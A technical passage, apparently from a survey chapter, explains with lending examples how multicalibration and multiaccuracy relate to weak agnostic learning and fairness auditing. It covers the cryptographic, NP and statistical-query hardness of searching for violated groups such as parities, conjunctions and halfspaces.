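The cost of keeping everyone in the sample is that the people outside the level set dilute the signal. In the worst case, the violated group holds a share $\gamma$ of the population, only a share $\varepsilon\lambda$ of its members fall in the level set, and the predictions for them are off by $\varepsilon$. The correlation is then $\varepsilon^2\lambda\gamma$. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues leave half of this as a margin for sampling error and for any remaining error on the level set, and require a learner that works at

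$$\rho = \frac{\varepsilon^2 \lambda \gamma}{2}.$$

For $\varepsilon = \lambda = \gamma = 0.1$, this is 0.00005. Among a million borrowers, the group would have 100,000 members. Of these, 1,000 would receive the value in question, and about 100 fewer of those 1,000 would repay than predicted. With $\pm 1$ labels, the learner must detect that some rule in $C$ is right 50.0025 percent of the time.

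If the learner does as well as the best rule, so that $\tau = \rho$, the limit is 25 million corrections. Scanning the groups directly would take at most 25,000 corrections, although each might require a pass over the whole class. If the learner achieves only $\tau = \rho^2$, which is still a polynomial relation, the limit rises to $10^{16}$.

No one could run the procedure with such numbers, and Hébert-Johnson and colleagues say they did not try to optimize it. Their theorem shows that its running time is polynomial in $1/\varepsilon$, $1/\lambda$ and $1/\gamma$ if the learner is efficient. Later algorithms, such as Okoroafor's, described in the previous section, are far more efficient, though Okoroafor's relies on an ERM oracle, which is stronger than a weak learner.

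### A learner from any multicalibration algorithm

The converse reduction shows that no method of building multicalibrated predictors can avoid agnostic learning altogether. It applies the multicalibration algorithm to a learning problem that may have nothing to do with loans, treating that problem's labels as outcomes. In this argument, labels $y$ and predictions $p(x)$ both range from $-1$ to $1$.

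Suppose some rule $c$ in $C$, which marks a group $S$, has correlation above $\rho$ with the labels. We don't know $c$, but at least one of three simple candidates must do reasonably well:

1. *Always answer $-1$.* If $S$ holds less than a share $\gamma$ of the population, $c$ already gives this answer for nearly everyone. Changing it on $S$ alters the correlation by at most $2\gamma$, so the constant rule has a correlation of at least $\rho - 2\gamma$.
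2. *Always answer with the sign of the average label.* If the average label is above $\rho/4$ in absolute value, so is the correlation of this rule.
3. *Answer with the sign of $p(x)$,* where $p$ is multicalibrated on the large groups in $C$ and on the whole population.

The third candidate covers the case where $S$ is large and the labels are fairly balanced. Writing $\mathbf{1}_S(x)$ for the indicator of $S$, we have

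$$\mathbb{E}[c(x)\,y] = 2\,\mathbb{E}[\mathbf{1}_S(x)\,y] - \mathbb{E}[y].$$

The left side is above $\rho$. The test for the second candidate uses a sample, so it may only establish that $|\mathbb{E}[y]|$ is below $\rho/2$, but even then $\mathbb{E}[\mathbf{1}_S(x)\,y]$ is at least $\rho/4$. If $p$ had no calibration error at all, it would follow that

$$\frac{\rho}{4} \le \mathbb{E}[\mathbf{1}_S(x)\,y] = \mathbb{E}[\mathbf{1}_S(x)\,p(x)] \le \mathbb{E}\,|p(x)| = \mathbb{E}[\mathrm{sign}(p(x))\,y].$$

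The first equality holds because $p$ is right on average over $S$, and the last because $p$ is calibrated on the population. With a permitted error of $\varepsilon$, the approximations cost at most $4\varepsilon$ in total. Testing the candidates on fresh examples and keeping the best one therefore gives a $(\rho, \tau)$-weak agnostic learner for any

$$\tau \le \min\left(\rho - 2\gamma,\; \frac{\rho}{4} - 4\varepsilon\right).$$

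With $\rho = 0.4$, $\gamma = 0.05$ and $\varepsilon = 0.01$, the two limits are 0.3 and 0.06, so $\tau$ can be as large as 0.06. If some rule in $C$ is right more than 70 percent of the time, the procedure finds one that is right at least 53 percent of the time.

Much of this loss comes from the proof. The displayed inequality needs only calibrated multiaccuracy. The earlier argument for yes-or-no decisions, which Kanade also presents, gives a stronger guarantee under the same assumption by working with $c$ itself instead of its members. Here it guarantees a correlation of 0.36, or 68 percent correct answers, if $\varepsilon = 0.01$ bounds both the multiaccuracy error for $\pm 1$ tests and the expected calibration error.

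The original bound gives no guarantee when $\rho \le 16\varepsilon$, so converting a multicalibration algorithm into a weak learner and back loses accuracy. Reaching $\varepsilon = \lambda = \gamma = 0.1$ requires a weak learner that works at $\rho = 0.00005$. To get that learner from a multicalibration algorithm using this bound, the algorithm's own error must be below about 0.000003. The equivalence is therefore between families of algorithms that can reach any desired accuracy in polynomial time. An algorithm whose error never falls below 0.1 would not provide a useful weak learner for small correlations.

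This reduction turns every hardness result for weak agnostic learning into one for multicalibration. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues conclude that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, any algorithm's running time must in general grow as some fixed power of the number of groups.

### Equal acceptance and error rates

*Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering* independently arrived at a similar equivalence for yes-or-no decisions. It audits a finished classifier to check whether every subgroup has nearly the same acceptance rate as the population. The auditor sees each person's protected attributes, outcome and decision, but not the other features used to make the decision, which a company may keep secret. The unfairness towards a group is the group's share of the population multiplied by the difference between its acceptance rate and the overall rate. An auditing algorithm must either return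 a group whose unfairness exceeds a threshold or report that the classifier is fair.

The decisions themselves serve as the labels here. Suppose a lender accepts half of all applicants but 80 percent of a group that makes up a fifth of them. The unfairness is $0.2 \cdot 0.3 = 0.06$. Now try to guess the lender's decisions by predicting "accepted" for members and "rejected" for everyone else. This is right for 16 percent of applicants who are accepted members and 46 percent who are rejected non-members, or 62 percent in all. Whenever the overall acceptance rate is one half, the accuracy of such a guess is

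$$\frac12 + 2 \cdot \Pr[x \in S] \cdot \bigl(\text{acceptance rate in } S - \tfrac12\bigr).$$

The group with the largest unfairness is therefore the one whose membership rule, or its opposite, best predicts the decisions. An algorithm that finds this group also finds the best predictor, and vice versa. To solve a learning problem with an auditor, we give it the problem's labels as if they were a lender's decisions and have it find the group that the lender treats unfairly.

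If the lender accepted 90 percent of applicants, the rule "everyone is accepted" would be right 90 percent of the time but would reveal no unfairness. The theorem therefore assumes an overall acceptance rate of one half. The reduction for multicalibration handles a similar problem by shifting the level set to its average, which gives every constant rule a correlation of zero.

Equal false-positive rates mean that the lender accepts the same share of future defaulters in every group. The equivalence also holds here if we discard everyone who repaid and apply the same argument to those who defaulted. The learner then has to work on the distribution of defaulters.

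Researchers already knew that it can be hard to train a good linear classifier with equal false-positive rates. The equivalence shows that even checking a trained classifier can be hard when there are too many groups to list.

The theorem also requires the learner to return a member of the class, because the auditor has to name a group. If the learner is improper, we can still extract a group from the rule $h$ it returns. A rule with values between $-1$ and 1 is an average of the threshold rules that answer 1 when $h(x)$ exceeds $t$ and $-1$ otherwise, over all $t$ from $-1$ to 1. At least one of these threshold rules correlates with the labels as well as $h$ does, and it divides the population into two groups. The errors it reveals are real, but the groups may lie outside $C$ and have no description that a regulator could use.

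### Predicting where a predictor will do badly

*When does a predictor know its own loss?* (Gollakota, Gopalan and Karan, 2025) adds another problem to the equivalence, that of determining whether someone else can forecast a predictor's squared error better than the predictor's own implied estimate. For example, a predictor that outputs 0.6 implies an estimate of $0.6 \cdot 0.4 = 0.24$.

In the first table of this section, the expected squared error is 0.27 for the self-employed and 0.22 for the others, because

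$$0.45 \cdot 0.4^2 + 0.55 \cdot 0.6^2 = 0.27, \qquad 0.70 \cdot 0.4^2 + 0.30 \cdot 0.6^2 = 0.22.$$

Averaged over the 200 borrowers, this is 0.24, as the predictor implies. But forecasting 0.27 for some borrowers and 0.22 for others is more accurate than forecasting 0.24 for everybody, and it separates the people whose predictions are too high from those whose predictions are too low. Gollakota and colleagues prove that any forecast of the loss that improves on the predictor's own estimate gives evidence of a multicalibration failure, and that such a failure can be used to make a better forecast. In their experiments, training a separate model to forecast a predictor's loss helped more when the predictor's multicalibration error was larger.

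### The limits of the equivalence

The reductions transfer worst-case hardness, over all possible labels, so they don't imply that the search is hard for a particular lender. *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering* stresses that if ordinary learning software solves the learning problem on some dataset, it also solves the auditing problem on that dataset. Any violation the software finds can be checked on fresh data, so no theoretical guarantee is needed. If it finds nothing, that result is only as reliable as the software's ability to detect faint correlations.

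The equivalence also holds between algorithms, not between the predictors or rules they produce. Casacuberta and colleagues show that a predictor can compete with the best rule in $C$ without being calibrated or multiaccurate. Running an agnostic learner once on the repayment data therefore doesn't guarantee a multicalibrated predictor. The correction loop has to call the learner repeatedly, each time on labels computed from the remaining errors.

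Even with a good learner, it is not easy to measure the total multicalibration error in the sum form, because the number of sign patterns to check doubles with each additional predicted value. But Okoroafor shows that for a predictor with 100 values, fewer than 400 well-chosen patterns give an estimate within a factor of 10, apart from sampling error.

The proof that much closer estimates can be intractable uses the maximum cut problem, which is to divide the nodes of a network into two sides so that as many links as possible run between them. Each node becomes a predicted value and each link becomes three individuals, so choosing a sign for each value puts its node on one side or the other. The difficulty is again computation rather than data. Measuring the total error takes about $(d + m)/\varepsilon^2$ examples for a predictor with $m$ values, while the known method for the swap version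 uses about $md/\varepsilon^2$. For $d = m = 100$, the total error needs 50 times fewer examples, even though it is harder to compute.

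## How hard the search is for particular classes of groups

Suppose each borrower's record has 50 independent yes-or-no attributes, with both answers equally likely. Let $T$ be a secret subset of the attributes. Borrowers with an odd number of "yes" answers in $T$ repay with probability 0.9, and everyone else repays with probability 0.1.

Every subset $U$ of the attributes defines a group in the same way, as the borrowers with an odd number of "yes" answers in $U$. There are about $10^{15}$ such groups, and each holds half the population. If $U$ differs from $T$, half of the borrowers in $U$'s group also have an odd number of "yes" answers in $T$ and repay with probability 0.9, while the other half repay with probability 0.1. The constant prediction 1/2 therefore equals the average repayment rate in every group except the one $T$ defines, where 90 percent repay.

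Identifying that group takes little data. Among 500 borrowers, being odd on $T$ should match repayment about 450 times, and being odd on any other subset about 250 times. By Hoeffding's inequality and the union bound, the probability that any wrong subset reaches 350 matches is below 0.5 percent. But counting the matches for every subset would take about 18 years at a billion checks per second.

### Learning parity with noise

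This would be easy without noise, because each borrower gives one linear equation, modulo 2, about which attributes belong to $T$, and *Constructive Approximation under Carleman's Condition, with Applications to Smoothed Analysis* (2025) notes that Gaussian elimination then solves the problem. Noise makes this method fail because elimination adds equations together. Each unknown is computed as a sum of about 25 labels, and when a tenth of the labels are wrong, that sum is wrong 49.8 percent of the time.

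We can still guess. Pick 50 borrowers with independent equations, solve as if their labels were clean, and check the answer on other borrowers. All 50 labels are clean with probability $0.9^{50}$, or 0.5 percent, so this takes about 200 tries. A laptop can therefore find the hidden group in the example above. The method soon breaks down for longer records or noisier outcomes:

| Attributes | Repayment rate in the hidden group | Borrowers that determine the answer | Expected tries |
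|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.9 | 500 | 200 |
| 100 | 0.9 | 920 | 38,000 |
| 100 | 0.6 | 15,000 | $1.5 \cdot 10^{22}$ |
| 500 | 0.9 | 4,400 | $7.6 \cdot 10^{22}$ |

Blum, Kalai and Wasserman found a faster method for labels this noisy. It collects an enormous number of examples and adds together pairs that agree on a whole block of attributes, which cancels the block. After a few rounds almost all attributes are gone, and each remaining equation is a sum of only about $\sqrt{n}$ labels, where $n$ is the number of attributes. Enough signal survives in such short sums for a majority vote to recover the answer. According to *Near Optimal Algorithms for Noisy $k$-XOR under Low-Degree Heuristic* (2026), this was still the best known running time in April 2026, at

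$$2^{\Theta(n/\log n)}$$

for a constant noise rate. That is slightly better than exponential and far from polynomial.

Cryptographers and learning theorists call this problem learning parity with noise. They usually assume that no randomized polynomial-time algorithm recovers a random secret subset with constant probability once $n$ is large. *Learning Latent Algebraic Structure from Ambiguous Set Observations* (2026) states this assumption formally. *Fitting and Learning Basis-Restricted Propositional Formulas* (September 2026) still listed the existence of a polynomial-time algorithm as an open question.

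Random noise is also the hardest case for parity groups. *Verifiable quantum advantage in extremely low depth* (2026) points out that, for evenly split attributes, known reductions turn agnostic learning of parities, where outcomes may follow no simple rule, into learning parity with random noise. A violated parity group can therefore be found in subexponential time whatever the outcomes look like.

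### Groups defined by a secret key

Parities are one class of groups, but Hébert-Johnson and colleagues use a more general argument from cryptography to support their claim that any algorithm must take at least $|C|^t$ time for some constant $t > 0$.

It uses pseudorandom functions, a family of functions $f_k$, one for each key $k$, that are quick to compute with the key but that nobody without it can efficiently tell apart from coin flips. For example, $f_k(x)$ could be the first bit of the encryption of the record $x$ under a standard cipher with a 128-bit key $k$. Each key defines a group containing everyone with $f_k(x) = 1$. This gives $2^{128}$ groups, each with about half the population, and testing membership in any one of them takes a tiny fraction of a second.

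If we choose a key at random and exactly the members of its group repay, a predictor that is multicalibrated on these groups and on the whole population must average near 1 on members and near 0 on everyone else. Its predictions will therefore match the outcomes of borrowers outside its training data.

Suppose instead that a separate coin flip decided each borrower's outcome. Then no algorithm could predict new borrowers' outcomes better than chance, however long it ran. Anyone with a multicalibration algorithm could therefore tell the cipher from coin flips by training a predictor and testing it on fresh data, and a fast algorithm would break the cipher.

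With $n$-bit keys there are $|C| = 2^n$ groups. If no attack on the functions takes less than $2^{tn}$ steps, multicalibration must take about

$$2^{tn} = |C|^t$$

steps as well. For $t = 1/2$ and 128-bit keys, that is about $10^{19}$. The conclusion depends on how secure the functions are. If we assume only that they resist polynomial-time attacks, the argument shows that the running time grows faster than any power of $\log|C|$, which is a weaker statement but still excludes an efficient search. As with parities, data are not the obstacle, since about 135 borrowers are enough to single out the key.

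No method can quickly search every class of easily computed groups. This general result is of little use to a lender, who has no interest in groups defined by a cipher. We need separate evidence about how hard it is to search conjunctions and halfspaces.

### Three kinds of hardness

The evidence for those classes comes in different forms, which rule out different things:

| Result | Unproved assumption | Algorithms it rules out |
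|---|---|---|
| NP-hardness | P ≠ NP | Efficient ones that must return a rule of a stated form |
| Cryptographic hardness | A particular problem is hard on random instances | All efficient ones |
| Statistical-query hardness | None | Those that see the data only through approximate averages |

The correction loop can use an improper learner, which may return a function outside the class of groups. An NP-hardness result that covers only proper learners is therefore an obstacle for an auditor who has to name a group in the class, but it doesn't rule out another method that produces a multicalibrated predictor efficiently.

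Statistical-query bounds need no assumption, and parities show why. A query asks for the average of some function $\varphi(x, y)$ with values between 0 and 1, and the answer may be off by a tolerance $\tau$. Let $g(x) = \varphi(x, 1) - \varphi(x, 0)$, and let $\chi_U(x)$ be $+1$ for borrowers who are odd on $U$ and $-1$ for the rest. In the opening example, the only part of the average that depends on the secret subset is

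$$0.4 \cdot \mathbb{E}[g(x)\,\chi_T(x)].$$

The functions $\chi_U$ are orthogonal, so the squares of $\mathbb{E}[g(x)\,\chi_U(x)]$ sum to at most 1 over all subsets $U$. Therefore, at most $0.16/\tau^2$ subsets can shift the answer by more than $\tau$. For all the others, the reply can be the same as if the outcomes were coin flips.

With $\tau = 0.001$, one query can test at most 160,000 subsets, so covering all $10^{15}$ takes about 7 billion queries. The correction algorithm uses only such averages, so the bound applies however it chooses its queries.

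But the guessing method solved the same problem in about 200 tries, because it treats each borrower as an exact equation and averages only when it checks the result. The statistical-query bound would hold even without noise, when elimination succeeds at once. Such a bound is therefore good evidence that a problem is hard for the methods people normally use on data, but weaker evidence that it is hard for every method.

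### Conjunctions and halfspaces on arbitrary data

Conjunctions are the simplest groups a lender might want to protect, and even for them the worst-case hardness results are nearly as strong as possible. *Agnostic Learning of Monomials by Halfspaces is Hard* (2010) proves that for any constant $\varepsilon > 0$, it is NP-hard to find a halfspace that correctly labels a fraction $1/2 + \varepsilon$ of given examples, even when some conjunction (also called a monomial) correctly labels a fraction $1 - \varepsilon$ of them.

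Suppose $\varepsilon = 0.01$ and half of all borrowers repaid. Then some conjunction describes a group containing about half the population, of whom about 98 percent repaid. A constant prediction of 0.5 is too low by about 0.48 for this group. Yet unless P = NP, no efficient algorithm is guaranteed to find a halfspace that predicts repayment correctly even 51 percent of the time.

The searcher in this theorem may return any halfspace, a much wider class than conjunctions. Every conjunction is a halfspace, because "self-employed and under 30" means that at least two of two conditions hold, so the theorem also covers a search for violated halfspaces. Earlier proofs dealt with halfspaces directly. According to *Weighted Polynomial Approximations* (2014), Feldman and colleagues showed in 2006 that even weak agnostic learning is NP-hard if the answer must be a halfspace, and Guruswami and Raghavendra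 showed that this remains true when all attributes are yes-or-no.

Kanade notes that when the answer doesn't have to be a halfspace, researchers don't believe the search for halfspaces is NP-hard, but they still conjecture that it has no efficient algorithm. Support for this conjecture comes from cryptography.

If borrowers repay exactly when they pass all of $k$ threshold tests, an intersection of $k$ halfspaces determines who repays. Every defaulter fails at least one test, so at least $1/k$ of the defaulters must fail the same test, which everyone who repaid passes. If half of all borrowers repaid and $k = 10$, the halfspace for that test predicts the outcome correctly at least 55 percent of the time. A weak agnostic learner for halfspaces would detect it, and boosting would turn the learner's answers into an accurate predictor for the whole intersection.

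But such a predictor could break encryption. In a public-key scheme, anyone can produce as many labelled examples as they like by encrypting zeros and ones. An algorithm that learns from these examples to predict the hidden bit from the ciphertext has learned to decrypt. Klivans and Sherstov showed that, for certain encryption schemes, an algorithm that can learn intersections of halfspaces can learn to decrypt. The number of halfspaces grows with the size of the records, so the argument rules out a learner that detects faint correlations but is less informative about strong ones.

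Two later results close most of that gap. Daniely (2016) assumed that no efficient algorithm can certify that a random system of parity equations, each with a few variables, has no solution that satisfies nearly all of them. Tiegel (2023) assumed that certain problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions, are hard in the worst case. Under either assumption, efficient algorithms can't noticeably beat coin-flipping on arbitrary data, even when some halfspace is almost always right. *Privacy for Free in Efficient Agnostic Halfspace Learning* (2026) still cites both papers, along with the NP-hardness results, for the hardness of the general case.

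A similar argument, with the roles reversed, applies to conjunctions. Suppose borrowers repay exactly when at least one of ten descriptions fits them, each description being a conjunction. Some description must fit at least a tenth of those who repaid and none of those who defaulted. If half of all borrowers repaid, that description fits at least 5 percent of all borrowers, and a flat prediction of 0.5 is off by 0.5 on that group. An efficient learner for conjunctions, proper or not, would thus give an efficient way to learn any rule of this "one of several descriptions" type. Computer scientists have sought such a method since the 1980s.

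### Uniform and Gaussian data

In all of these results except the ones on parities and ciphers, someone may choose the records as well as the outcomes. The search is easier when the records are well behaved, but only up to a limit, which the parity example shows.

Suppose borrowers have 100 independent, evenly split attributes, and a secret subset $T$ of eight determines their repayment rate. A conjunction that specifies all eight describes one borrower in 256, and the repayment rate in that group is 0.9 or 0.1. If a conjunction leaves out even one of the eight, exactly half of the group it describes repay. The repayment rate for a partial description therefore doesn't show whether the search is getting closer to $T$. Finding a violated conjunction means finding $T$ among 186 billion possible subsets of eight attributes.

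With $k$ secret attributes, trying every subset of size $k$ takes about $n^k$ steps. *Constructive Approximation under Carleman's Condition* reports that the best known algorithm takes $n^{ck}$ steps for some constant $c < 1$, and that no known algorithm has an exponent that grows more slowly than $k$. Each violated group makes up a share $\gamma = 2^{-k}$ of the population. If the exponent must grow in proportion to $k$, searching for violated conjunctions takes time $n^{\Omega(\log(1/\gamma))}$, which is polynomial in $n$ when $\gamma$ is fixed but not when $\gamma$ shrinks as $n$ grows.

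The same problem arises for halfspaces, with much larger groups. Let $T$ contain 25 attributes, and consider the halfspace of borrowers who answer "yes" to at least 13 of them. This group contains half the population. About 58 percent of the group have an odd count (13, 15, 17 and so on), and 56 percent of the whole group repay. A weak learner for halfspaces has to detect this elevated repayment rate.

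Allowing the learner to return something other than a halfspace doesn't make the problem easier. We can replace one attribute in every record with a fresh coin flip and run the learner again. If the attribute belongs to $T$, the outcomes are now unrelated to the records, so no rule will work on new data. If it doesn't, the halfspace is as good as before, so the learner must return a rule that works. Repeating this for each attribute reveals $T$.

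In general, the correlation $\rho$ between the halfspace and the outcomes is proportional to $1/\sqrt{k}$, so an exponent proportional to $k$ is also proportional to $1/\rho^2$. If noisy parities are as hard to learn as they seem, finding a violated halfspace therefore takes at least $n^{\Omega(1/\rho^2)}$ time.

The bounds for Gaussian data have the same form. These are records of $d$ independent measurements, each following a bell curve. *Privacy for Free in Efficient Agnostic Halfspace Learning* reports that statistical-query algorithms need time

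$$d^{\,\Omega(1/\alpha^2)}$$

to get within $\alpha$ of the error rate of the best halfspace, and that the known algorithm for this case, polynomial regression, nearly matches the bound. Ignoring constants, the exponent is 100 for $\alpha = 0.1$ and 10,000 for $\alpha = 0.01$.

A nearly identical bound holds for all algorithms if we assume that learning with errors is hard. Learning with errors resembles learning parity with noise, except that the equations use numbers modulo some larger $q$ and the labels contain small random errors instead of flips. Under the same assumption, *Near-Optimal Cryptographic Hardness of Learning With Homogeneous Halfspaces Under Gaussian Marginals* (2026) proves hardness for halfspaces whose boundary passes through the centre of the data. Each of these contains exactly half the population, so the hardness isn't caused by small groups.

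### Two assumptions under attack in 2026

In October 2026, AI models at OpenAI and Anthropic separately refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which stated that, for some constant $c > 0$, every algorithm for 3-SAT needs at least $2^{cn}$ steps. 3-SAT is the problem of deciding whether some setting of $n$ yes-or-no variables satisfies a list of conditions on three variables each. Anthropic's *A $2^{o(n)}$ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) gives an algorithm that, for every $c > 0$, takes fewer than $2^{cn}$ steps once $n$ is large enough.

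The NP-hardness results above still hold, because they assume only that P ≠ NP. But we can no longer take the customary next step of inferring from NP-hardness that the search takes exponential time. This makes no practical difference for now. Szeider calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that OpenAI's algorithm amounts to trying every possibility on any input with fewer than $2^{131071}$ variables and clauses.

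The bound $|C|^t$ requires pseudorandom functions that resist attack for exponential time. A search for a key can be written as a 3-SAT problem, but the formula needs a variable for every step of the computation on every example. It has far more variables than the key has bits, so an algorithm that runs in time slightly below exponential in the number of variables may be no faster than trying every key. The refutation therefore doesn't disprove the assumption that such functions exist, though it removes one reason to be confident that exponential hardness is common.

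The other development is a new quantum algorithm for some versions of learning with errors whose equations have extra algebraic structure. It is described in a statement by the Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG), *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026). In the simplest case it takes $n^{O(\log n)}$ steps, only slightly more than polynomial. The algorithm does not work on ordinary, unstructured learning with errors, which the halfspace results use. If it did, it would undercut the bounds for Gaussian data, at least against quantum computers. Anthropic reported no faster attack on the unstructured problem, quantum or classical, and CIRG counts the failure to find one as meaningful evidence that unstructured lattice systems are secure.

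### What a failed search is worth

Repayment is unlikely to depend on whether a borrower has an odd number of 25 attributes. *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering* points out that people routinely use boosting, logistic regression and neural networks to learn rules from classes that are hard in the worst case. NP-hardness means only that every efficient method fails on some datasets, so the search could still be easy on every real lender's data.

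This objection is weaker against the cryptographic results, which aren't about rare worst cases. For parities, nearly every secret subset is believed to be hard to find, even though the records themselves are simple. But the outcomes still have to follow an unusual rule, and the objection seems right for someone who only wants to find and repair violations.

The situation is different for a regulator who wants to know that no violation remains. Suppose the regulator fits a logistic regression to a large sample of the borrowers in the opening example. If $T$ contains at least two attributes, no single attribute is correlated with repayment, so all the weights come out near zero and the model predicts 1/2 for everyone. It would make the same predictions if repayment were a coin flip. A decision tree also fails, because splitting on an attribute in $T$ doesn't improve the predictions until the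 tree has split on all the others in $T$. In both cases the regulator finds no violation, even though half of the population has a repayment rate 40 percentage points above its prediction.

Better software might catch this example, but the hardness results mean that no efficient program can catch all such examples, if their assumptions hold. A report of "no violation found" therefore needs a further premise, about the data or about which kinds of violation can occur. A regulator can gather some evidence for such a premise by planting violations, for instance by changing some recorded outcomes among young renters in a copy of the data, and checking whether the software finds them. Success would show that the software can find violations of that strength in groups of that kind, but not that it would find one in a group defined by a parity.

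None of this is necessary when the class is small enough to scan, as with the conjunctions of four conditions. If the sample has enough borrowers, a scan that finds nothing does certify that no large group in the class has a violation above the permitted error.

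## Whether multiaccuracy alone is easier to compute

A proof from November 2026 shows that a lender who cares only about group averages, and so needs only multiaccuracy, still faces the obstacles in the previous section. Results from 2025 had suggested that such a lender might avoid them. This seemed possible because the proof that multicalibration is as hard as weak agnostic learning relies on calibration, which multiaccuracy doesn't require. A weak agnostic learner is enough to build a multiaccurate predictor, but without a reduction in the other direction, multiaccuracy might have been tractable even for classes that nobody can search efficiently, such as halfspaces.

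### Multiaccurate predictions that say nothing about the outcome

In *How Global Calibration Strengthens Multiaccuracy*, Casacuberta and colleagues construct a predictor that passes every test in $C$ but is useless for predicting outcomes. In lending terms, suppose half of borrowers have a steady income, half have savings and half have a guarantor, each independently of the others. Borrowers repay exactly when they have at least two of the three. The predictor counts the lack of a guarantor instead of having one, so it outputs 1 for people with at least two of "income", "savings" and "no guarantor". The class $C$ contains every test that ignores the guarantor.

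| Income and savings | Guarantor | Number | Repaid | Predicted probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both | Yes or no | 200 | 200 | 1 |
| One of the two | Yes | 200 | 200 | 0 |
| One of the two | No | 200 | 0 | 1 |
| Neither | Yes or no | 200 | 0 | 0 |

Among people with one of the two, half repaid and half received the prediction 1, so the average prediction is right. The other predictions are exact, so the predictor is multiaccurate with $\varepsilon = 0$. But only 200 of the 400 people who received a 1 repaid, and so did 200 of the 400 who received a 0. No function of the prediction is therefore correlated with repayment, and recalibrating the predictor would turn every prediction into 1/2. Yet the rule "has a steady income" belongs to $C$ and is right for 600 of the 800 borrowers, which gives it a correlation of 1/2 with repayment.

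The same thing can happen with almost any class of efficiently computable tests, if pseudorandom functions exist. Take a rule $f$ in $C$ with values $\pm 1$ that divides the population in half, and a pseudorandom rule $g$ that no test in $C$ can tell from coin flips. Let

$$p^*(x) = \frac12 + \frac{f(x) + g(x)}{4}, \qquad p(x) = \frac12 + \frac{f(x) - g(x)}{4}.$$

No test distinguishes the error $p^* - p = g/2$ from noise. The true probability is 1/2 wherever $p$ is 0 or 1. Where $p$ is 1/2, half the people are certain to repay and the other half are certain to default. So about half of the people at each predicted value repay, while $f$ has a correlation of about 1/2 with the outcomes.

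Both constructions show only that such predictors exist. Least-squares regression on income and savings would not produce the predictor in the table. The impossibility result also applies only to post-processing that uses $p(x)$ and ignores the record $x$. In the table, averaging the predictions over people with the same income and savings, which uses $x$, gives 1, 1/2 and 0, the best possible predictions without knowing about the guarantor.

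For parity groups, too, looking at more than $p(x)$ is enough. Casacuberta and colleagues note that achieving multiaccuracy for parities is at least as hard as learning parity with noise. A multiaccurate predictor must correlate with the secret parity about as strongly as the outcomes do. We see outcomes only for randomly drawn borrowers, but we can compute the predictor on any record we like. This lets a classical algorithm of Goldreich and Levin quickly find every parity that correlates noticeably with the predictor. For other classes, finding a test that correlates with $p$ may itself be hard.

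### A guarantee when some rule is right more than 75 percent of the time

A single multiaccurate predictor is still useful if some rule in $C$ is good enough. Let $h$ answer "yes" with probability $p(x)$ and "no" otherwise, and let $c$ be a rule with values $\pm 1$ and correlation $\rho$ with the outcomes. Then $c$ disagrees with the outcomes on a share $(1 - \rho)/2$ of the population. By multiaccuracy, $h$ disagrees with $c$ at most $\varepsilon$ more often than that. Whenever $h$ is wrong, either $c$ is wrong too or $h$ disagrees with $c$, so

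$$\Pr[h(x) \ne y] \le \frac{1 - \rho}{2} + \frac{1 - \rho}{2} + \varepsilon = 1 - \rho + \varepsilon.$$

The correlation of $h$ with the outcomes is therefore at least $2\rho - 1 - 2\varepsilon$, the bound that Casacuberta and colleagues prove. This means that the error rate of $h$ is at most twice that of the best rule in $C$, plus $\varepsilon$. If the best rule is wrong 5 percent of the time, $h$ is wrong at most about 10 percent of the time. If the best rule is wrong 25 percent of the time, so that $\rho = 1/2$, the bound allows $h$ to be no better than a coin flip, which is what happens in the example with the guarantor.

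The paper's introduction states the bound for the sign of $2p(x) - 1$, which means guessing "yes" whenever $p(x)$ exceeds 1/2. However, its theorem and proof concern $2p(x) - 1$ itself, which corresponds to the randomized answers of $h$, and the bound can fail for the sign. Suppose 240 of 300 borrowers repaid and $C$ contains only the test that covers everyone. The predictor gives 1 to 200 people, of whom 140 repaid, and 0.4 to the other 100, all of whom repaid. Its average is 0.8, which matches the repayment rate as required. Since $\rho = 0.6$, the bound guarantees a correlation of 0.2. The randomized rule achieves exactly that by being right 60 percent of the time on average, but the sign is right for only 140 of the 300 borrowers.

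Boosting can improve a learner's answers, but it can't extend this guarantee to weaker correlations. Casacuberta and colleagues prove that no general method can, if pseudorandom functions exist. For any threshold $\rho$ between 0 and 1, they construct a class that can be learned efficiently when the best correlation is slightly above $\rho$, but not when it is exactly $\rho$.

Each rule in this class has a secret key. On a share $1 - \rho$ of the population, the rule encodes the key with an error-correcting code, and on the remaining share $\rho$ it is a pseudorandom function with that key. A correlation above $\rho$ can't come from the pseudorandom part alone, so the labels must contain some information about the encoded key, and a decoder can recover the key. If the labels on the encoded part are coin flips, the rule still has correlation $\rho$, but finding any correlation requires breaking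 the pseudorandom function.

So in 2025 it was reasonable to suspect that multiaccuracy was the easier problem. The paper left open whether an algorithm could learn by calling a multiaccuracy oracle repeatedly.

### An equivalence with a different target

In *Robust Learning with Optimal Error*, Blanc (2026) states that multiaccuracy is equivalent to agnostic learning with optimal error. Blanc measures error differently from the way it is measured in the guarantor example, which is why the claim seems to contradict that example.

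Suppose a rule $c$ in $C$ originally determined the labels, and an adversary then corrupted a share $\eta$ of them. Blanc wants a rule $h$ that is close to the clean rule $c$. Since nobody knows which rule was the clean one, $h$ has to satisfy

$$\Pr[h(x) \ne c(x)] \le \Pr[y \ne c(x)] + \varepsilon \quad \text{for every } c \in C.$$

This is Stavropoulos's shift multiaccuracy for an unchanging population. It is therefore ordinary multiaccuracy if $h$ answers "yes" with probability $p(x)$ and $C$ also contains the negative of each rule. It is also the first step in the proof of the $2\rho - 1$ bound.

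Randomizing can halve a learner's worst-case error. Suppose two rules in $C$ differ only on one record, which makes up a share $2\eta$ of the population. An adversary who may corrupt a share $\eta$ can make the labels on that record look like fair coin flips, whichever rule is the clean one. A learner that always gives the same answer there may be wrong on the whole $2\eta$, while one that tosses a coin is wrong on a share $\eta$ on average under either rule.

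In the guarantor example, we can treat "has a steady income" as the clean rule and the outcomes as that rule with 25 percent of its labels corrupted. The predictions also differ from the rule for 25 percent of borrowers, so the predictor is optimal by Blanc's standard, but it matches the recorded outcomes only half the time. The multicalibration algorithms need an agnostic learner in the usual sense, which is judged by its agreement with the recorded outcomes. Blanc's result therefore doesn't establish whether multiaccuracy gives such a learner.

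### Tests that ignore the order of the attributes

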